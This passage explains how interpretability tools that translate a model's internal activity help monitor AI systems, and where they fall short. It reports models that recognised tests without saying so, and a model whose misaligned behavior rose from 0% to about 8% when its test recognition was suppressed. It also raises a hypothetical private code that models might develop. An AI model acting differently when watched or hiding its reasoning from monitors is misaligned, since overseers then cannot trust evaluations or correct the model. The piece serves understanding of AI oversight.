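This objective rewards text that carries information, whether or not a person would read it correctly, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing in the training explicitly encourages faithful explanations. They found that the texts nonetheless became more informative to readers as training went on, and they checked their main examples with other methods. An engineer might have predicted from the objective that the two copies would instead develop a private code, in which "tulip", say, meant that the model was suspicious. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used the tool to find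 cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

That kind of information can change a forecast considerably. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behavior in 0% of Anthropic's existing tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity that accompanied its recognition of tests, the rate rose to about 8%. Anyone relying on the test scores would have predicted far too few failures. The 8% is also an uncertain forecast of ordinary use, because suppressing the activity may have changed other things about the model.

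Anthropic now uses tools that translate its models' internal activity to help monitor them, but Lindsey wrote that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The tools are becoming more necessary because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

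Monitoring can catch a failure as it develops, but a translation describes what a model is doing with an input it has already received. By contrast, an engineer who reads the rule "if this square is dirty, suck" knows what the robot will do on a dirty square before it reaches one.
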